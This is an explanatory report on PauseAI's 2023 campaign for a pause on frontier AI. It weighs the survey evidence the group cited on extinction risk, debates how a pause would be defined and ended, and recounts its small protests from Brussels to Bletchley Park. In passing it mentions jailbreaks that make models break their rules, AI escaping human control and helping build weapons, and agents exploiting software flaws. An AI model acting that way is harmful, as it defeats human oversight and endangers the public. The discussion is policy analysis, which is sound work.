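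The median answer for the worst outcome was 5 per cent. Forty-eight per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more, and a quarter put it at zero. "Half" is therefore a fair rounding, but "extremely bad" covers more than the end of humanity. PauseAI also left out the median, which would have made the risk in its aircraft comparison sound much lower.

AI Impacts also asked about extinction directly, but put each version of the question to a smaller random group. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and its median was 5 per cent. The other estimated the chance of the same outcome through human failure to control AI, and its median was 10 per cent. At least half of the second group therefore gave 10 per cent or more, so PauseAI's sentence is almost exactly right for this version, which only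 162 people answered. The result is also slightly odd, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be likelier than all of them combined. AI Impacts attributed this to either chance differences between the groups or the tendency to find a more detailed story more believable.

The newest comparable results, from October 2023, are in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in 2025), which reports answers from 2,778 researchers at six conferences and journals. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was still 5 per cent, but the share who gave it 10 per cent or more had fallen from 48 to 38 per cent. On three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, that share was between 41 and 51 per cent, and it was again highest on the question about losing control. PauseAI could still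 say "half" if it cited that question, but "more than a third" would be safer.

Only 15 per cent of the people contacted in 2023 took part, so worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responded in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. More importantly, respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 per cent. If a few campaigners had inflated the result, this group's median should have been lower.

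The meaning of the survey numbers is less clear. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions never specified how extinction would come about. When a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, existential threat was not the main answer, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent when asked for a number and still spend most days worrying about disinformation.

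A bigger problem with the aircraft comparison is that aircraft engineers can calculate the chance of a crash from tests and past flights, while AI researchers are guessing about a machine that doesn't exist. Grace and colleagues warn against treating the answers as a reliable guide. Most people would also want to ground an aircraft they thought had a 10 per cent chance of crashing, but most AI researchers did not want the equivalent for AI. Asked in 2023 which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 5 per cent chose "much slower" and 30 per cent "somewhat slower", while 39 per cent chose a faster pace. PauseAI could not have known this in May, because the survey took place that autumn. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping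 frontier development.

### "More than 60%" of Americans

The press release also cited "a recent survey in the United States" in which more than 60 per cent of the public favoured a pause. PauseAI did not identify the pollster, sample or question, so the figure is hard to judge. In its 2024 proposal, it put American support at 64 to 69 per cent. Meindertsma told the podcast that about 70 per cent supported slowing down and about 60 per cent banning superintelligence, and he mentioned another survey that found three-to-one support for a treaty.

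These percentages are close, but they come from different questions. Someone who wants AI companies to slow down may not want them to stop, and even a supporter of a six-month pause might oppose one with no end date. CBS News made the same distinction in the headline of *Will AI harm humans?*, about a September 2026 poll: Americans want to slow AI development "but not stop it". The 60 per cent is a believable sign of public unease but poor evidence of support for what PauseAI asked for.

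Greenberg, the podcast's host, also objected that people may tell a pollster they want a pause and then vote on health care or schools, and that politicians know this. Meindertsma replied, "I think you're probably right."

### Nobody can define "provably safe"

By the time of the podcast, Meindertsma wanted the pause to last until developers could build "provably safe" AI. He meant that they could guarantee mathematically, before release or even before training, that a system would not do something very dangerous, such as escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon.

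Greenberg tested this with an example from Meindertsma's own field. An AI that can find bugs in code can also find security holes that the code's authors don't know about. The same AI would help a programmer repair software and a criminal break into it, and it has no way to tell whose code it is reading. It is hard to see how anyone could prove such an AI safe without proving that it can't read code at all.

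Meindertsma conceded that he was not convinced anyone could build a provably safe system. He said "I have no idea how to build it" and that he did not know exactly how to define it. He claimed instead that existing systems are "provably not safe". People had jailbroken virtually every large language model, which means they had found a prompt that gets the model to break its own rules.

This reply uses "provably" in a much weaker sense. One successful jailbreak shows that a model can break its rules, but a proof of safety would have to cover every possible prompt. Breaking a rule is also different from being dangerous. Greenberg pointed out that a flashlight isn't provably safe either, since someone could hit a person over the head with it. Meindertsma agreed that a different standard was needed and suggested letting mathematicians and safety experts set it. He said a safe system might simply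 be one that could not escape human control.

Mathematicians can prove things about software, but they need an exact statement of what the program should do. Nobody has one for "does not help anyone do serious harm". If nobody ever finds one, a pause until AI is provably safe is a permanent ban. PauseAI accepted this in its 2024 proposal, writing that alignment may be unsolvable and that, if so, governments should never allow the training. That position is consistent, but the word "pause" understates how long the ban could last.

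### Nobody knows when it would end

Developers might reasonably object to stopping work without knowing what would let them start again. Greenberg called this a "weird limbo", and Meindertsma admitted that his proposal was "a bit vague". He answered that governments could reverse a pause if it came too early, but not the creation of a superintelligence.

The asymmetry is real and is probably his best argument, but a long pause is only partly reversible. People who would have benefited from a medicine that AI helped to discover would not get back the years they lost when the pause ended. Governments might also find a pause hard to lift once they had built an agency around it.

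Meindertsma's conditions also varied. In the article, he and Barten wanted alignment "decisively solved", along with the problems of combining humanity's different values and of unforeseen side effects. No society has solved the problem of unforeseen side effects for any major technology. On the podcast, he asked only for agreement that developers could continue "to some degree, safely enough", and agreement on who would own and control the result. People might be able to meet this second standard, but it doesn't specify how safe is safe enough. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a survey of American and Chinese experts on what would justify continuing would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

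### The careless would catch up

If responsible companies stop, less scrupulous companies or countries could overtake them. Meindertsma called this "definitely a risk" and expected people to carry on if governments designed the pause badly. PauseAI also warned in 2024 that a pause can backfire.

His remedy was to control the chip supply chain, which answers the objection better for small rogue groups than for large countries. A small group cannot make its own chips, so export controls and sales records could stop it. A large country may already own plenty of chips, and it can refuse inspections and try to build its own chip industry. Cutting off its supply might slow it down for some years but would also give it less reason to sign a treaty. PauseAI's requirement that every UN member sign makes a treaty even harder to reach, because any single government could block it by refusing.

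So the objection is a good reason not to pause alone for long, as PauseAI had said from the beginning. Whether it also rules out a joint pause depends on whether the United States and China could each be confident of catching the other cheating, which nobody has tested.

### Progress could pile up behind the pause

Even if every country obeyed, chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause. If, for example, the computation a given budget buys doubled every year, the first lab to restart after five years could do a training run 32 times larger for the same money. Society would then face one large jump instead of several smaller ones, with less time to notice problems.

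PauseAI's proposed limits on publishing algorithms and improving hardware would reduce this build-up, with the drawbacks already described. Its proposed agency could also let developers resume in small steps, since every large training run would need approval. That would work if governments lifted the pause deliberately, but not if the treaty collapsed and everyone rushed to use five years of accumulated progress at once.

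Meindertsma gave a different answer when Greenberg suggested that Altman might prefer to find and fix each model's faults before building the next. He said the steps were already "incredibly large". Training is so expensive that a company wants a big improvement for its money, and competition pushes it to release the result quickly. If he was right, there was no gradual progress for a pause to interrupt. That makes the build-up less of a reason to keep going, though a jump of 32 times would still be worse than a smaller one.

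### The danger was too far away

Greenberg also suggested to Meindertsma that the models of the time had obvious limitations and had not caused a major disaster. Meindertsma agreed that "you don't want to pause too early", because these systems can be very valuable. But developers can't predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, so if they wait for clear evidence of danger, they may get it from the dangerous model itself. This was the reasoning behind his 1 per cent threshold, though he gave no calculation showing that the risk had passed it.

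He did point out that researchers' forecasts of superhuman AI had been getting earlier. Grace and colleagues found the same thing. In 2022 their respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047. But in the six years before 2022, the date had moved by only one year. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. If a change of wording can move a forecast by almost 70 years, the forecast isn't much use to either side for deciding when to pause.

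By 2026 the objection was much weaker. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that AI systems designing their own successors were a futuristic idea "until recently", and that companies are now starting to pursue it. PauseAI's press release had also said that GPT-4 could not hack effectively, but warned that this skill might be only a few innovations away. A signatory of Pacing the Frontier now reports that AI agents can find and exploit security holes in real software.

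But the threshold PauseAI chose looks too early in hindsight. Companies have trained many models far beyond GPT-4, and none has caused anything close to extinction. That does not refute an argument based on a small chance of extinction, but a pause at GPT-4 would have deprived people of several years of useful AI systems, and the systems it would have blocked so far have not been the ones he feared.

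## The first protests in Brussels, London and San Francisco, May 2023

PauseAI wanted governments to impose the pause, but its supporters' first protests targeted companies. Between 19 and 24 May 2023, small groups protested outside Google DeepMind in London, OpenAI in San Francisco, Microsoft in Brussels, and a London lecture hall where Sam Altman was about to speak. Meindertsma attended the Brussels protest and dealt with the press, so it best shows how he thought a protest should work.

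### Noon on Rue Montoyer

The protest was set for Tuesday 23 May, from 11:45 to 13:00, outside the Microsoft Innovation Center at Rue Montoyer 51, in the EU quarter and a short walk from the European Parliament. Volpicelli called the building Microsoft's lobbying office. The press release for journalists gave the time as noon, which left the protesters 15 minutes to get ready.

Anyone who wanted to attend had to sign up on the Discord server, where volunteers also discussed the plan. This kept the organising in one place, but a passer-by in Brussels who wanted to take part would have had to join the server first.

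PauseAI wrote on its announcement page that it chose Microsoft because the company had invested in OpenAI and was part of the race between AI companies. It added that Microsoft was "in a good position to take responsibility" and support a pause. This seems inconsistent with PauseAI's own argument that companies would not stop by themselves. Perhaps PauseAI wanted Microsoft to support a pause imposed by governments, but it did not say so.

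According to Volpicelli, the protest was against an event about AI that Microsoft was hosting in Brussels that day, which PauseAI's announcement did not mention. The timing was also good because Sundar Pichai was in Brussels that week to meet legislators. The month before, the members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act had called for an international conference on AI, similar to the summit PauseAI was demanding.

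PauseAI wrote its press release in Dutch and English but not in French, the main language of Brussels. It was presumably aiming at Dutch and Flemish newspapers and the international press. A direct approach worked instead. Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that he contacted a journalist in Brussels and pitched the event as probably "the first anti-AI protest in the world".

### Five people or seven

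Volpicelli reported five protesters in an article published the next day. Meindertsma remembered seven, but he was speaking at least six months later, so five is the more reliable figure. Both could be right if two people arrived late, or if Meindertsma included someone who was only taking photographs.

Meindertsma also remembered telling the journalist that Altman would speak at the location. Altman was not in Brussels that day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Altman in Europe to Scout Future Office* (2023) puts him at an event in Warsaw on the Tuesday, due in Paris that afternoon or evening and in Britain on Wednesday.

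The memory has some basis, though. VentureBeat's *As critics circle, Sam Altman hits the road to hype OpenAI*, published that April, lists Brussels among the 17 cities on Altman's tour, and Reuters' *OpenAI CEO's threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash* (2023) reports that he cancelled a scheduled visit to the city. He may have been due at Microsoft's event and dropped out. More likely, Meindertsma confused the cancelled visit with the Microsoft event. PauseAI's announcement explained in a full paragraph why the protest was at Microsoft but did not mention that Altman would be there, though his attendance would have been a better reason than any it gave. It quoted Altman only as one of several technology leaders who had warned about the danger.

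### What five people got for it

By Meindertsma's account, the protesters talked with the journalist, Volpicelli, about AI safety for half an hour. The second paragraph of the resulting article quoted a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable." The article also set out PauseAI's demands and quoted Meindertsma's worry that AI was progressing faster than alignment. Volpicelli called the demonstration "puny" and the group "small but devoted". Meindertsma was happy with the coverage and later described the article as very fair, since the group were not professional protesters.

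In a response that did not mention a pause, Microsoft said it was "optimistic" about AI and that everyone building or using the technology had an obligation to do so responsibly.

The rest of the coverage was thin. In *Update from Campaign for AI Safety*, an allied group's newsletter, Samoylov celebrated the story in Politico's subscription service and recorded a second placard, "Build AI safely or don't build AI at all." PauseAI's list of media coverage credits both Politico and Euronews with covering the Brussels protest, but Khatsenkova's Euronews article, written three weeks later, does not mention it. In the article, Meindertsma explains at some length why he wanted one government to "step up" and organise a summit, which was arguably more useful to him than a description of the five-person protest. The list includes no Dutch-language coverage of the protest, so the Dutch press release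 may have achieved nothing.

### Two people and some brownies in London

The London protests began four days before the one in Brussels. Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old master's student at University College London (UCL), organised them. In a plan on its website, PauseAI (2023) listed four sessions:

- Friday 19 May, noon to 2 pm, outside Google DeepMind in King's Cross
- Saturday 20 and Sunday 21 May, noon to 2 pm, outside a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI
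- Monday 22 May, 5 to 8 pm, outside DeepMind again

The times were well chosen because DeepMind's staff would be going out for lunch on Friday and going home on Monday evening. The conference was a good place to recruit people who already took the risk seriously. Stewart hoped to get up to 30 people to the first protest and then to hold protests regularly, perhaps every week.

Stewart planned to keep to the public pavement so that the protest would be entirely legal. Protesters could wear costumes, and the tone was to be "informative, inclusive and even humorous". He would write the press release, post on three online forums, and print copies of the pause letter to hand out and a two-person banner with PauseAI's logo. He did not plan to print placards in bulk, because he was short of time and did not know which messages would work. Instead, the plan listed nearly 30 possible slogans, from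 "Solve alignment first" to "We killed off the Neanderthals; will AI kill us off?"

There were about as many slogans as hoped-for protesters, but a reporter from a local newspaper found only two people there. Foot (2023), in *Watch out! The robots are coming*, identified them as Stewart and Joseph Miller, a 23-year-old research engineer in AI. They had a banner that took two people to hold, and a table with academic papers and chocolate brownies.

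Foot gave no date for the protest but wrote that BT's plan to cut 55,000 jobs dominated the news that day. BT announced the cuts on Thursday 18 May, so he was almost certainly describing the Friday session. The Monday session seems to have gone ahead too. On Wednesday 24 May, Kahn (2023) wrote in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance* that PauseAI protesters had begun picketing DeepMind "earlier this week". He did not say how many people took part, and neither journalist mentioned the weekend sessions at the conference.

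Stewart told Foot that AI was plausibly a bigger threat to humanity's existence than climate change, and Miller explained how an AI that improves itself could quickly overtake Einstein. Both said they weren't singling out DeepMind. Foot reported all this fairly, but he also wrote about BT's job cuts, universal basic income and the film *Terminator 2*. He could not get a comment from DeepMind.

Two years later, Foot recalled in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* that his paper had been the only one to report the protest. Kahn and Volpicelli had also mentioned it in a sentence each, but only Foot described it.

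### San Francisco, where nobody seems to have counted

The San Francisco protest is much less well documented. The announcement, *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023), scheduled it to start at 1 pm on 20 May outside OpenAI's office on 18th Street. The organisers, who did not give their names, chose OpenAI because GPT-4 was the leading model and because they thought the company had drastically accelerated AI by letting outside developers connect GPT-4 to other software through plugins. They also expressed "a lot of respect" for OpenAI's work and its staff.

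The timing was worse than in London. The three days began on Saturday 20 May, so the protesters would have spent the first two outside an office at the weekend. The announcement does not mention any event there that might have attracted journalists.

The protest probably took place, since PauseAI lists it among its past protests and Volpicelli wrote on 24 May that the group had protested outside OpenAI's offices. But Volpicelli was in Brussels and most likely heard this from Meindertsma, so the two sources may not be independent. PauseAI's list gives only 20 May for this protest, while the London entry covers all four days, which might mean that the picket ended early. The number of protesters is unknown.

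### Three protests that were each the first

Supporters of PauseAI presented each of the three protests as the first. The San Francisco organisers promised "the first protest in history to address AI safety", Foot's newspaper put "first ever" in its headline about London, and Meindertsma made the same claim for Brussels. By the announced times, London was first by more than a day, so only the London claim can be right.

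PauseAI nevertheless describes the Brussels protest as its first public action, and Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) repeats this. But PauseAI's list marks some protests as "not officially PauseAI", and London on 19 May isn't one of them. Stewart's plan was also on PauseAI's website, he asked protesters to follow its code of conduct, and he brought a banner with its logo. This weakens the possible defence that Stewart was a local volunteer acting on his own initiative, while Brussels was the first protest by Meindertsma and the people around him.

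PauseAI's first protest was in London on 19 May 2023 and probably consisted of two people. The official version may start with Brussels because that was the founder's own protest and Politico reported on it. The Politico article also mentions the London and San Francisco protests, so the correct order was already public.

None of the three protests was the first against AI, because Hollywood's screenwriters had been picketing studios since 2 May, partly over the use of AI to write scripts. The London protest may still have been the first street protest about AI causing human extinction.

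### Altman's queue at University College London

On 24 May, the day after the Brussels protest, Altman spoke at UCL. Kahn described a queue for the 985-seat hall that ran up several flights of stairs and most of the way down the block. The queue passed about half a dozen young men holding signs that said OpenAI should give up on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental tasks as well as a person. One of them accused Altman through a megaphone of having a Messiah complex.

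The protesters were friendlier to those in the queue and stopped to talk with people who asked what the protest was about. The Verge quoted Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student who studied existential risk, as hoping that Altman was "selling a grift", because there would be less to fear if Altman was exaggerating what his company could build.

Stewart had helped to organise this protest as well. He told Kahn that his group was not affiliated with PauseAI, though they shared many goals, and PauseAI also lists the protest as unofficial. This is a little odd, since he had organised PauseAI's protest at DeepMind only days earlier. His demand was also nearly the same as PauseAI's: no systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had "solved alignment". But PauseAI was a month-old chat server and did not require exclusive membership. Intentionally or not, the separation also spared PauseAI from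 having to answer for the man with the megaphone, whose remarks about Altman's ego fit poorly with a code of conduct that requires respect.

During the same tour, Altman came out after a talk to argue with a few student protesters whose signs called on him to "stop the AGI suicide race". No one protesting outside OpenAI's offices got to speak with him. Business Insider, citing The Guardian, places the encounter at a speech to an Oxford University business society. This may have been a separate event from the London one, or the society may have been involved in the London event.

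The UCL protest also got more prominent press coverage than the one at DeepMind. Stewart was involved in both, and they took place in London within a week of each other, but a local newspaper covered the DeepMind protest while Fortune and The Verge covered the one at UCL. The UCL protest was larger and louder, which may have helped, but the main difference was surely that reporters had already come to see Altman and had to walk past the protesters.

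Two days later, Kahn (2023), in *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, took the pickets at UCL and DeepMind as signs that "a grassroots movement is building". He wrote that the most sensible thing might be for the companies to follow the protesters' advice. About six people are known to have picketed at UCL and two at DeepMind, and Stewart was probably at both.

### A company's door or a government's

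Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that he looked for a place with other people around, where it would "make sense from a narrative perspective" to protest, such as a company, a parliament or the venue of an event. Microsoft's office met both conditions on 23 May, but it was an odd place to demand a summit, because Microsoft cannot call one and the European Parliament was nearby.

A protest outside a company is easier to report. A reporter can explain in one sentence why people worried about AI are standing outside the firm that funds OpenAI, and can then ask the firm for a reply, as Volpicelli did. Five people outside a parliament are easily lost among other protesters. But a protest at a company looks like an appeal to the company, and PauseAI had already concluded that such appeals would fail.

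Meindertsma tried to reach the government separately, through a meeting with the European Commission official that was scheduled for the same Tuesday but later postponed. If it had gone ahead, he would have met the press and a policymaker on one trip, and choosing Microsoft would have had little downside for him.

PauseAI soon moved its protests from companies to political institutions. Its list includes protests at the UN building in New York on 3 June and in London's Parliament Square on 8 June. In February 2026, it brought about 100 protesters to the European Parliament in Brussels. Inside, the group's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, asked members to support a pause in the development of superintelligence, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.

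### Going ahead with five

Meindertsma could have waited until he had a larger crowd. A journalist can call a protest of five people "puny", and a politician who reads that may reasonably conclude that few voters care.

But he might have waited a long time. Stewart had aimed for 30 people in a city as large as London and got two. Nearly three years later, in February 2026, PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at a march through King's Cross, and it needed other groups' help to organise the march.

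Waiting would also have made the protests less novel. Meindertsma noticed that journalists covered the first protests well and later ones basically not at all, and he worried that the story would become boring. PauseAI's supporters held three protests in five days, each the first of its kind.

The wording on the signs matters more at protests this small, because there is little else to report. The Brussels placard gave a number and an objection to it, and Volpicelli put it near the top of his article. Stewart's pitch was broader, which may well have appealed to more people in the queue but made it harder to fit on a sign. He told Kahn that AI threatened jobs and the economy and brought bias, misinformation and polarisation, and he mentioned the existential threats last.

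## Protests from June to November 2023

After May, PauseAI's volunteers took their demand mostly to governments. They protested on nine days between early June and early November 2023, and most of their requests concerned the first AI Safety Summit, an international meeting about the risks of frontier models. The British government announced on 7 June that it would host the summit that autumn.

| Date | Place | Aimed at | Request |
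|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | UN headquarters, New York | Governments in general | Hold a summit to halt dangerous AI |
| 8 June | Parliament Square, London | British politicians | Hold a summit to pause AI |
| 16 June | Convention centre, Melbourne | Australian government | Lead on a pause, and press for one at the British summit |
| 29 June | Office for AI, London | Rishi Sunak, the prime minister | Pause in Britain before the summit |
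| 13 and 18 July | Foreign Office, London | UN Security Council | Pause the largest training runs worldwide |
| 11 August | Wijnhaven, The Hague | Dutch government | Pause, and give priority to AI risk |
| 21 October | Seven places in six countries, as announced | Politicians, companies and summit guests | Work towards a ban on superintelligent AI |
| 1 November | Bletchley Park | The same three groups | Ban it now, and pause indefinitely |

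Turnout figures are scarce. "Several activists" came to the Melbourne protest, according to the Campaign for AI Safety, an allied group. The only other evidence is Meindertsma's estimate, from around December, that the largest protest so far had drawn maybe 20 people. PauseAI also lists a protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco on 29 September, but marks it as unofficial.

### A summit, and then a pause before it

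PauseAI (2023) announced the New York event as a candlelit vigil starting shortly before sunset on a Saturday. A vigil suited a tiny group because people don't expect one to draw a crowd. The UN was also a better place than Microsoft's office to ask governments for a summit, although few diplomats were likely to be at work on a Saturday evening. Most of the press release repeated the Brussels one, including the aircraft comparison.

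Five days later, volunteers went to Parliament Square to demand what PauseAI called "a summit to pause AI development". The government had announced its summit the day before. Sunak had promised a summit about safety, not a pause, so the protesters still had something to ask for, but PauseAI now needed new requests.

In Melbourne, Michael Huang organised a protest outside a talk by Sam Altman. Volunteers planned to stand at the main entrance as the audience arrived and again as it left. In its press release, PauseAI asked the Australian government to "take the lead" on a pause and to make the pause a priority at the British summit. Only the second request was realistic, since Australia had a place at the summit but no frontier lab to stop.

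PauseAI also began citing a survey of AI safety researchers instead of the one of machine learning researchers. The safety researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction ranged from 2 to 98 per cent and averaged 30. The new figure was more alarming but weaker as evidence, since many people go into AI safety because they already think the risk is high.

At the protest on 29 June, PauseAI asked Sunak to pause AI development in Britain before the summit. Sunak had just set up an AI safety taskforce with £100 million and put the investor Ian Hogarth in charge. PauseAI pointed out that Sunak also wanted the taskforce to "dramatically speed up UK AI capability", while Hogarth had written a newspaper article in April called "We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI". The protesters wanted Sunak to side with Hogarth. Their request suited its target better than any other that summer, because Sunak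 could have tried a pause without anyone else's consent, and it would have affected a leading lab, Google DeepMind, which is in London.

PauseAI now argued that a global pause was "far more likely if we implement a national one first". This contradicted the Brussels press release, which had called for a joint pause. Two weeks later, outside the Foreign Office, volunteers returned to the original position, arguing that countries compete just as companies do, so "we need global measures".

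The two positions are compatible if one country pauses briefly to bring the others into negotiations, and PauseAI did suggest that Britain and the United States could pause just until the summit. Still, an official who read all the press releases might have been unsure which policy the group wanted. Each protest was more sensible, but the series was less consistent, because PauseAI asked each target for whatever that target could conceivably do.

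### The Security Council's first meeting on AI

Britain held the presidency of the UN Security Council in July 2023 and used it to call the Council's first meeting on AI, for 18 July. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, would chair it. PauseAI therefore protested at his ministry on 13 July, from 4.30 to 5.30 pm, and called the meeting "the first moment where a global Pause could be decided upon".

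That was very optimistic, because the meeting was for hearing experts and starting a discussion among the Council's 15 members. Any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, could have vetoed a resolution. PauseAI also described the Council as a place to form a treaty, but the Council passes resolutions, and countries usually negotiate treaties elsewhere.

Volunteers returned to the Foreign Office at the same hour on the 18th, while the Council was meeting and Cleverly was away in New York. PauseAI reused its press release from the 13th, changing little more than the date. The contact for the protest was Alistair Stewart, who had organised the first London protests in May. PauseAI had also planned a protest at the UN that day but cancelled it, and evidently had nobody in New York at the time who could do what Stewart did in London.

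### The Hague

PauseAI first protested in the Netherlands at least three months after it was founded. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) advertised the protest for Friday 11 August, from 4 to 5 pm, at Wijnhaven in the centre of The Hague.

The protesters probably chose Wijnhaven because it is next to the towers of the justice and interior ministries. The interior ministry was responsible for digital policy at the time, and civil servants leaving for the weekend would have walked past. The protest outside DeepMind was also timed for when staff went home.

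The timing was less favourable. Parliament was in summer recess, and the cabinet had resigned in July, leaving caretaker ministers who could hardly start a major new policy. However, the parties were preparing for an election in November. A volunteer who reached the right party official that week might have got AI mentioned in a manifesto, but there is no sign that anyone did.

PauseAI described the protest as a demand for a pause. In its newsletter afterwards, the Campaign for AI Safety described it more mildly, saying the activists had called on their government to prioritize reducing the risks of AI. This may just be a loose paraphrase, but it would also fit the Dutch petition from June, in which Meindertsma had toned down the language about extinction to get more signatures.

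The newsletter is also the fullest account of what happened. Volunteers gave speeches, talked with local people, handed out flyers and enjoyed each other's company. The newsletter does not include the speakers' names or a head count, but Meindertsma's estimate implies that no more than about 20 people came.

PauseAI wrote a press release in Dutch and English, as it had for Brussels. Its list of media coverage includes no Dutch report of the protest. The list is incomplete, since it lacks van Heezik's long article in De Groene Amsterdammer, but a small group that collects its press cuttings would probably have included a report on its first protest in the Netherlands.

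### The Campaign for AI Safety

Much of the record of these months comes from the Campaign for AI Safety, a small Australian organisation run by Nik Samoylov. It had roughly the same goals as PauseAI but used different methods. It advertised PauseAI's street protests to its subscribers, commissioned polls, rented billboards and responded to government consultations.

The polls were partly for its own use. Samoylov had tested the phrase "God-like AI" and found that people reacted badly to it, especially older people. PauseAI's press release of 29 June quoted Hogarth's headline, which contained the phrase, so the people writing the releases either had not seen the research or were not persuaded by it. A later poll by Roy Morgan, an Australian polling company, found that 57 per cent of Australians thought AI created more problems than it solved.

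The Campaign also ran a student competition to draft a treaty for an AI moratorium, and made submissions to governments and parliaments in several countries, including in Canada and the state of South Australia. The work was slow and few people would see it, but it reached officials who would not see a protest.

The Campaign operated on very little money, with 37.33 Australian dollars in the bank at the end of June 2023. It paid for advertising in bursts as donations came in, and in the autumn it asked subscribers to fund advertisements in London before the summit.

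The newsletters also include a rare measure of public response, the signature count for a British petition by Greg Colbourn calling for a worldwide moratorium. The petition had 38 signatures at the start of August and 40 later that month. In September, the Campaign for AI Safety reported 48, and the reported number was still 48 after the international protest on 21 October. Samoylov may have forgotten to update it, and PauseAI's flyers may not have mentioned the petition. Even so, 48 signatures is very few for a petition that a newsletter had promoted for months.

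Other partners had narrower roles. One was ControlAI, the campaign group whose plan for a single international developer Meindertsma had discussed. It ran a larger advertising campaign in London before the summit and commissioned a YouGov poll in which 60 per cent of the British public backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. In Ottawa, a group called Align the World organised the October protest itself.

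### Seven places, or eight countries

PauseAI planned the 21 October protest as a single event across many cities. It chose a date eleven days before the summit, on a Saturday, when volunteers with jobs could come but parliaments and ministries would be closed.

The central organisers supplied the date, a shared web page, the press release and the requests. PauseAI (2023) had a separate request for each of three groups:

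- **Policymakers** should stop companies from building a superintelligence, with rules that apply before training starts.
- **Companies** should say publicly that they would support a pause in principle, even if competition kept them from stopping alone.
- **Summit guests** should put safety ahead of economic growth.

The request to companies is cleverer than the one PauseAI made of Microsoft in May. A company in a race can't easily stop, so the request is for a statement, which would be much easier to give and would help politicians who wanted to act. A lab that had signed the extinction statement would also find it awkward to refuse.

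Local volunteers handled everything else. They found a location, set the starting time and took sign-ups, mostly through their own forms or Facebook pages. PauseAI's page ended its list of cities with an invitation to add another country through the Discord server.

The list kept changing as a result. In September it had San Francisco, London, Jerusalem, Brussels and The Hague, plus Italy and Germany with no city named. The final version dropped Brussels, Jerusalem, Italy and Germany and added Boston, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen, for a total of seven cities in six countries. However, the press release on the same page gave the total as eight countries, including Israel and Germany, and an essay promoting the event, *The International PauseAI Protest*, gave it as seven. Jerusalem probably dropped out because of the war that began on 7 October.

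It is unclear how many of these protests took place. Meindertsma later told Clearer Thinking that there had been protests in Germany and Denmark, and 21 October is the only date in PauseAI's list that matches a protest in either country. So the Berlin protest may have gone ahead after all. He didn't mention Canada or Australia, but he was listing countries from memory, and volunteers had certainly protested in Australia in June.

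The message also varied locally. PauseAI's press release was about superintelligence, but Stewart, speaking for the London protest in Parliament Square, began with job losses and disinformation. He then discussed AI in criminal sentencing, cyberattacks and surveillance by powerful states, and raised human extinction near the end, according to Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*. He had used much the same order in May. Stewart was also slightly more optimistic about politicians than before, because the British government seemed to take the matter more seriously than others did.

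The promotional essay was franker than most protest literature. Its author was confident that the risk from AI was unacceptable but left open whether a pause would reduce it, so a reader could agree with the whole essay and still reasonably decide not to attend.

PauseAI expected the day to be the largest protest ever for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin". It may well have been, since the earlier ones were so small. But if no site drew more than 20 people, the seven sites drew at most 140 in total, and probably far fewer. The London protest was also unluckily timed, because about 100,000 people marched through central London in support of the Palestinians that afternoon and finished near Downing Street, a few minutes' walk from Parliament Square.

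### Outside the fence at Bletchley Park

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, about 50 miles from London. It was PauseAI's most suitable protest target that year, because the group had asked for an international summit since its first weeks and this one brought together ministers from the United States and China, the heads of AI companies and much of the world's technology press.

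PauseAI repeated its three requests from October word for word but made its main demand stronger (PauseAI, 2023). In October it had urged politicians to "work towards" a ban on superintelligent AI, and now it wanted an immediate ban and an indefinite pause on frontier research. It was reacting to Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, who had called a pause premature and did not expect the meeting to produce "hard controls".

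In the press release, Meindertsma praised Britain for its leadership but thought it lacked urgency. He compared a 2020 forecast, which put human-level AI in 2055, with a current average of 2026. Forecasts that move by 29 years in three years are not very reliable, which is a fair argument for caution but also a reason not to rely on the 2026 date.

In *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, Rowley (2023) described the scene for a London local paper. It was raining, and metal fences and roadblocks kept everyone so far back that she could not see the grass of the park. Police patrolled the edges on foot, bicycles and horses. The placards read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer".

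One protester, Kabir Kumar, told her that he had an eight-year-old sister and wanted her to live to be an adult. He also suggested that an AI might cause a nuclear winter to cool its servers. A local man passing by brought up *The Terminator*.

The delegates were behind fences and would have had trouble seeing or hearing the protest. The protesters wanted to reach journalists, and this time some came. Rowley and New Scientist both covered the protest.

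### What the governments signed

The UK government (2023) announced on the first day of the summit that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed on a declaration. Diplomats normally settle the wording of such declarations in advance, so the protest outside probably didn't change it.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through misuse or because people fail to control them. They admitted that nobody fully understands what these models can do. The signatories included the United States, China and the Netherlands.

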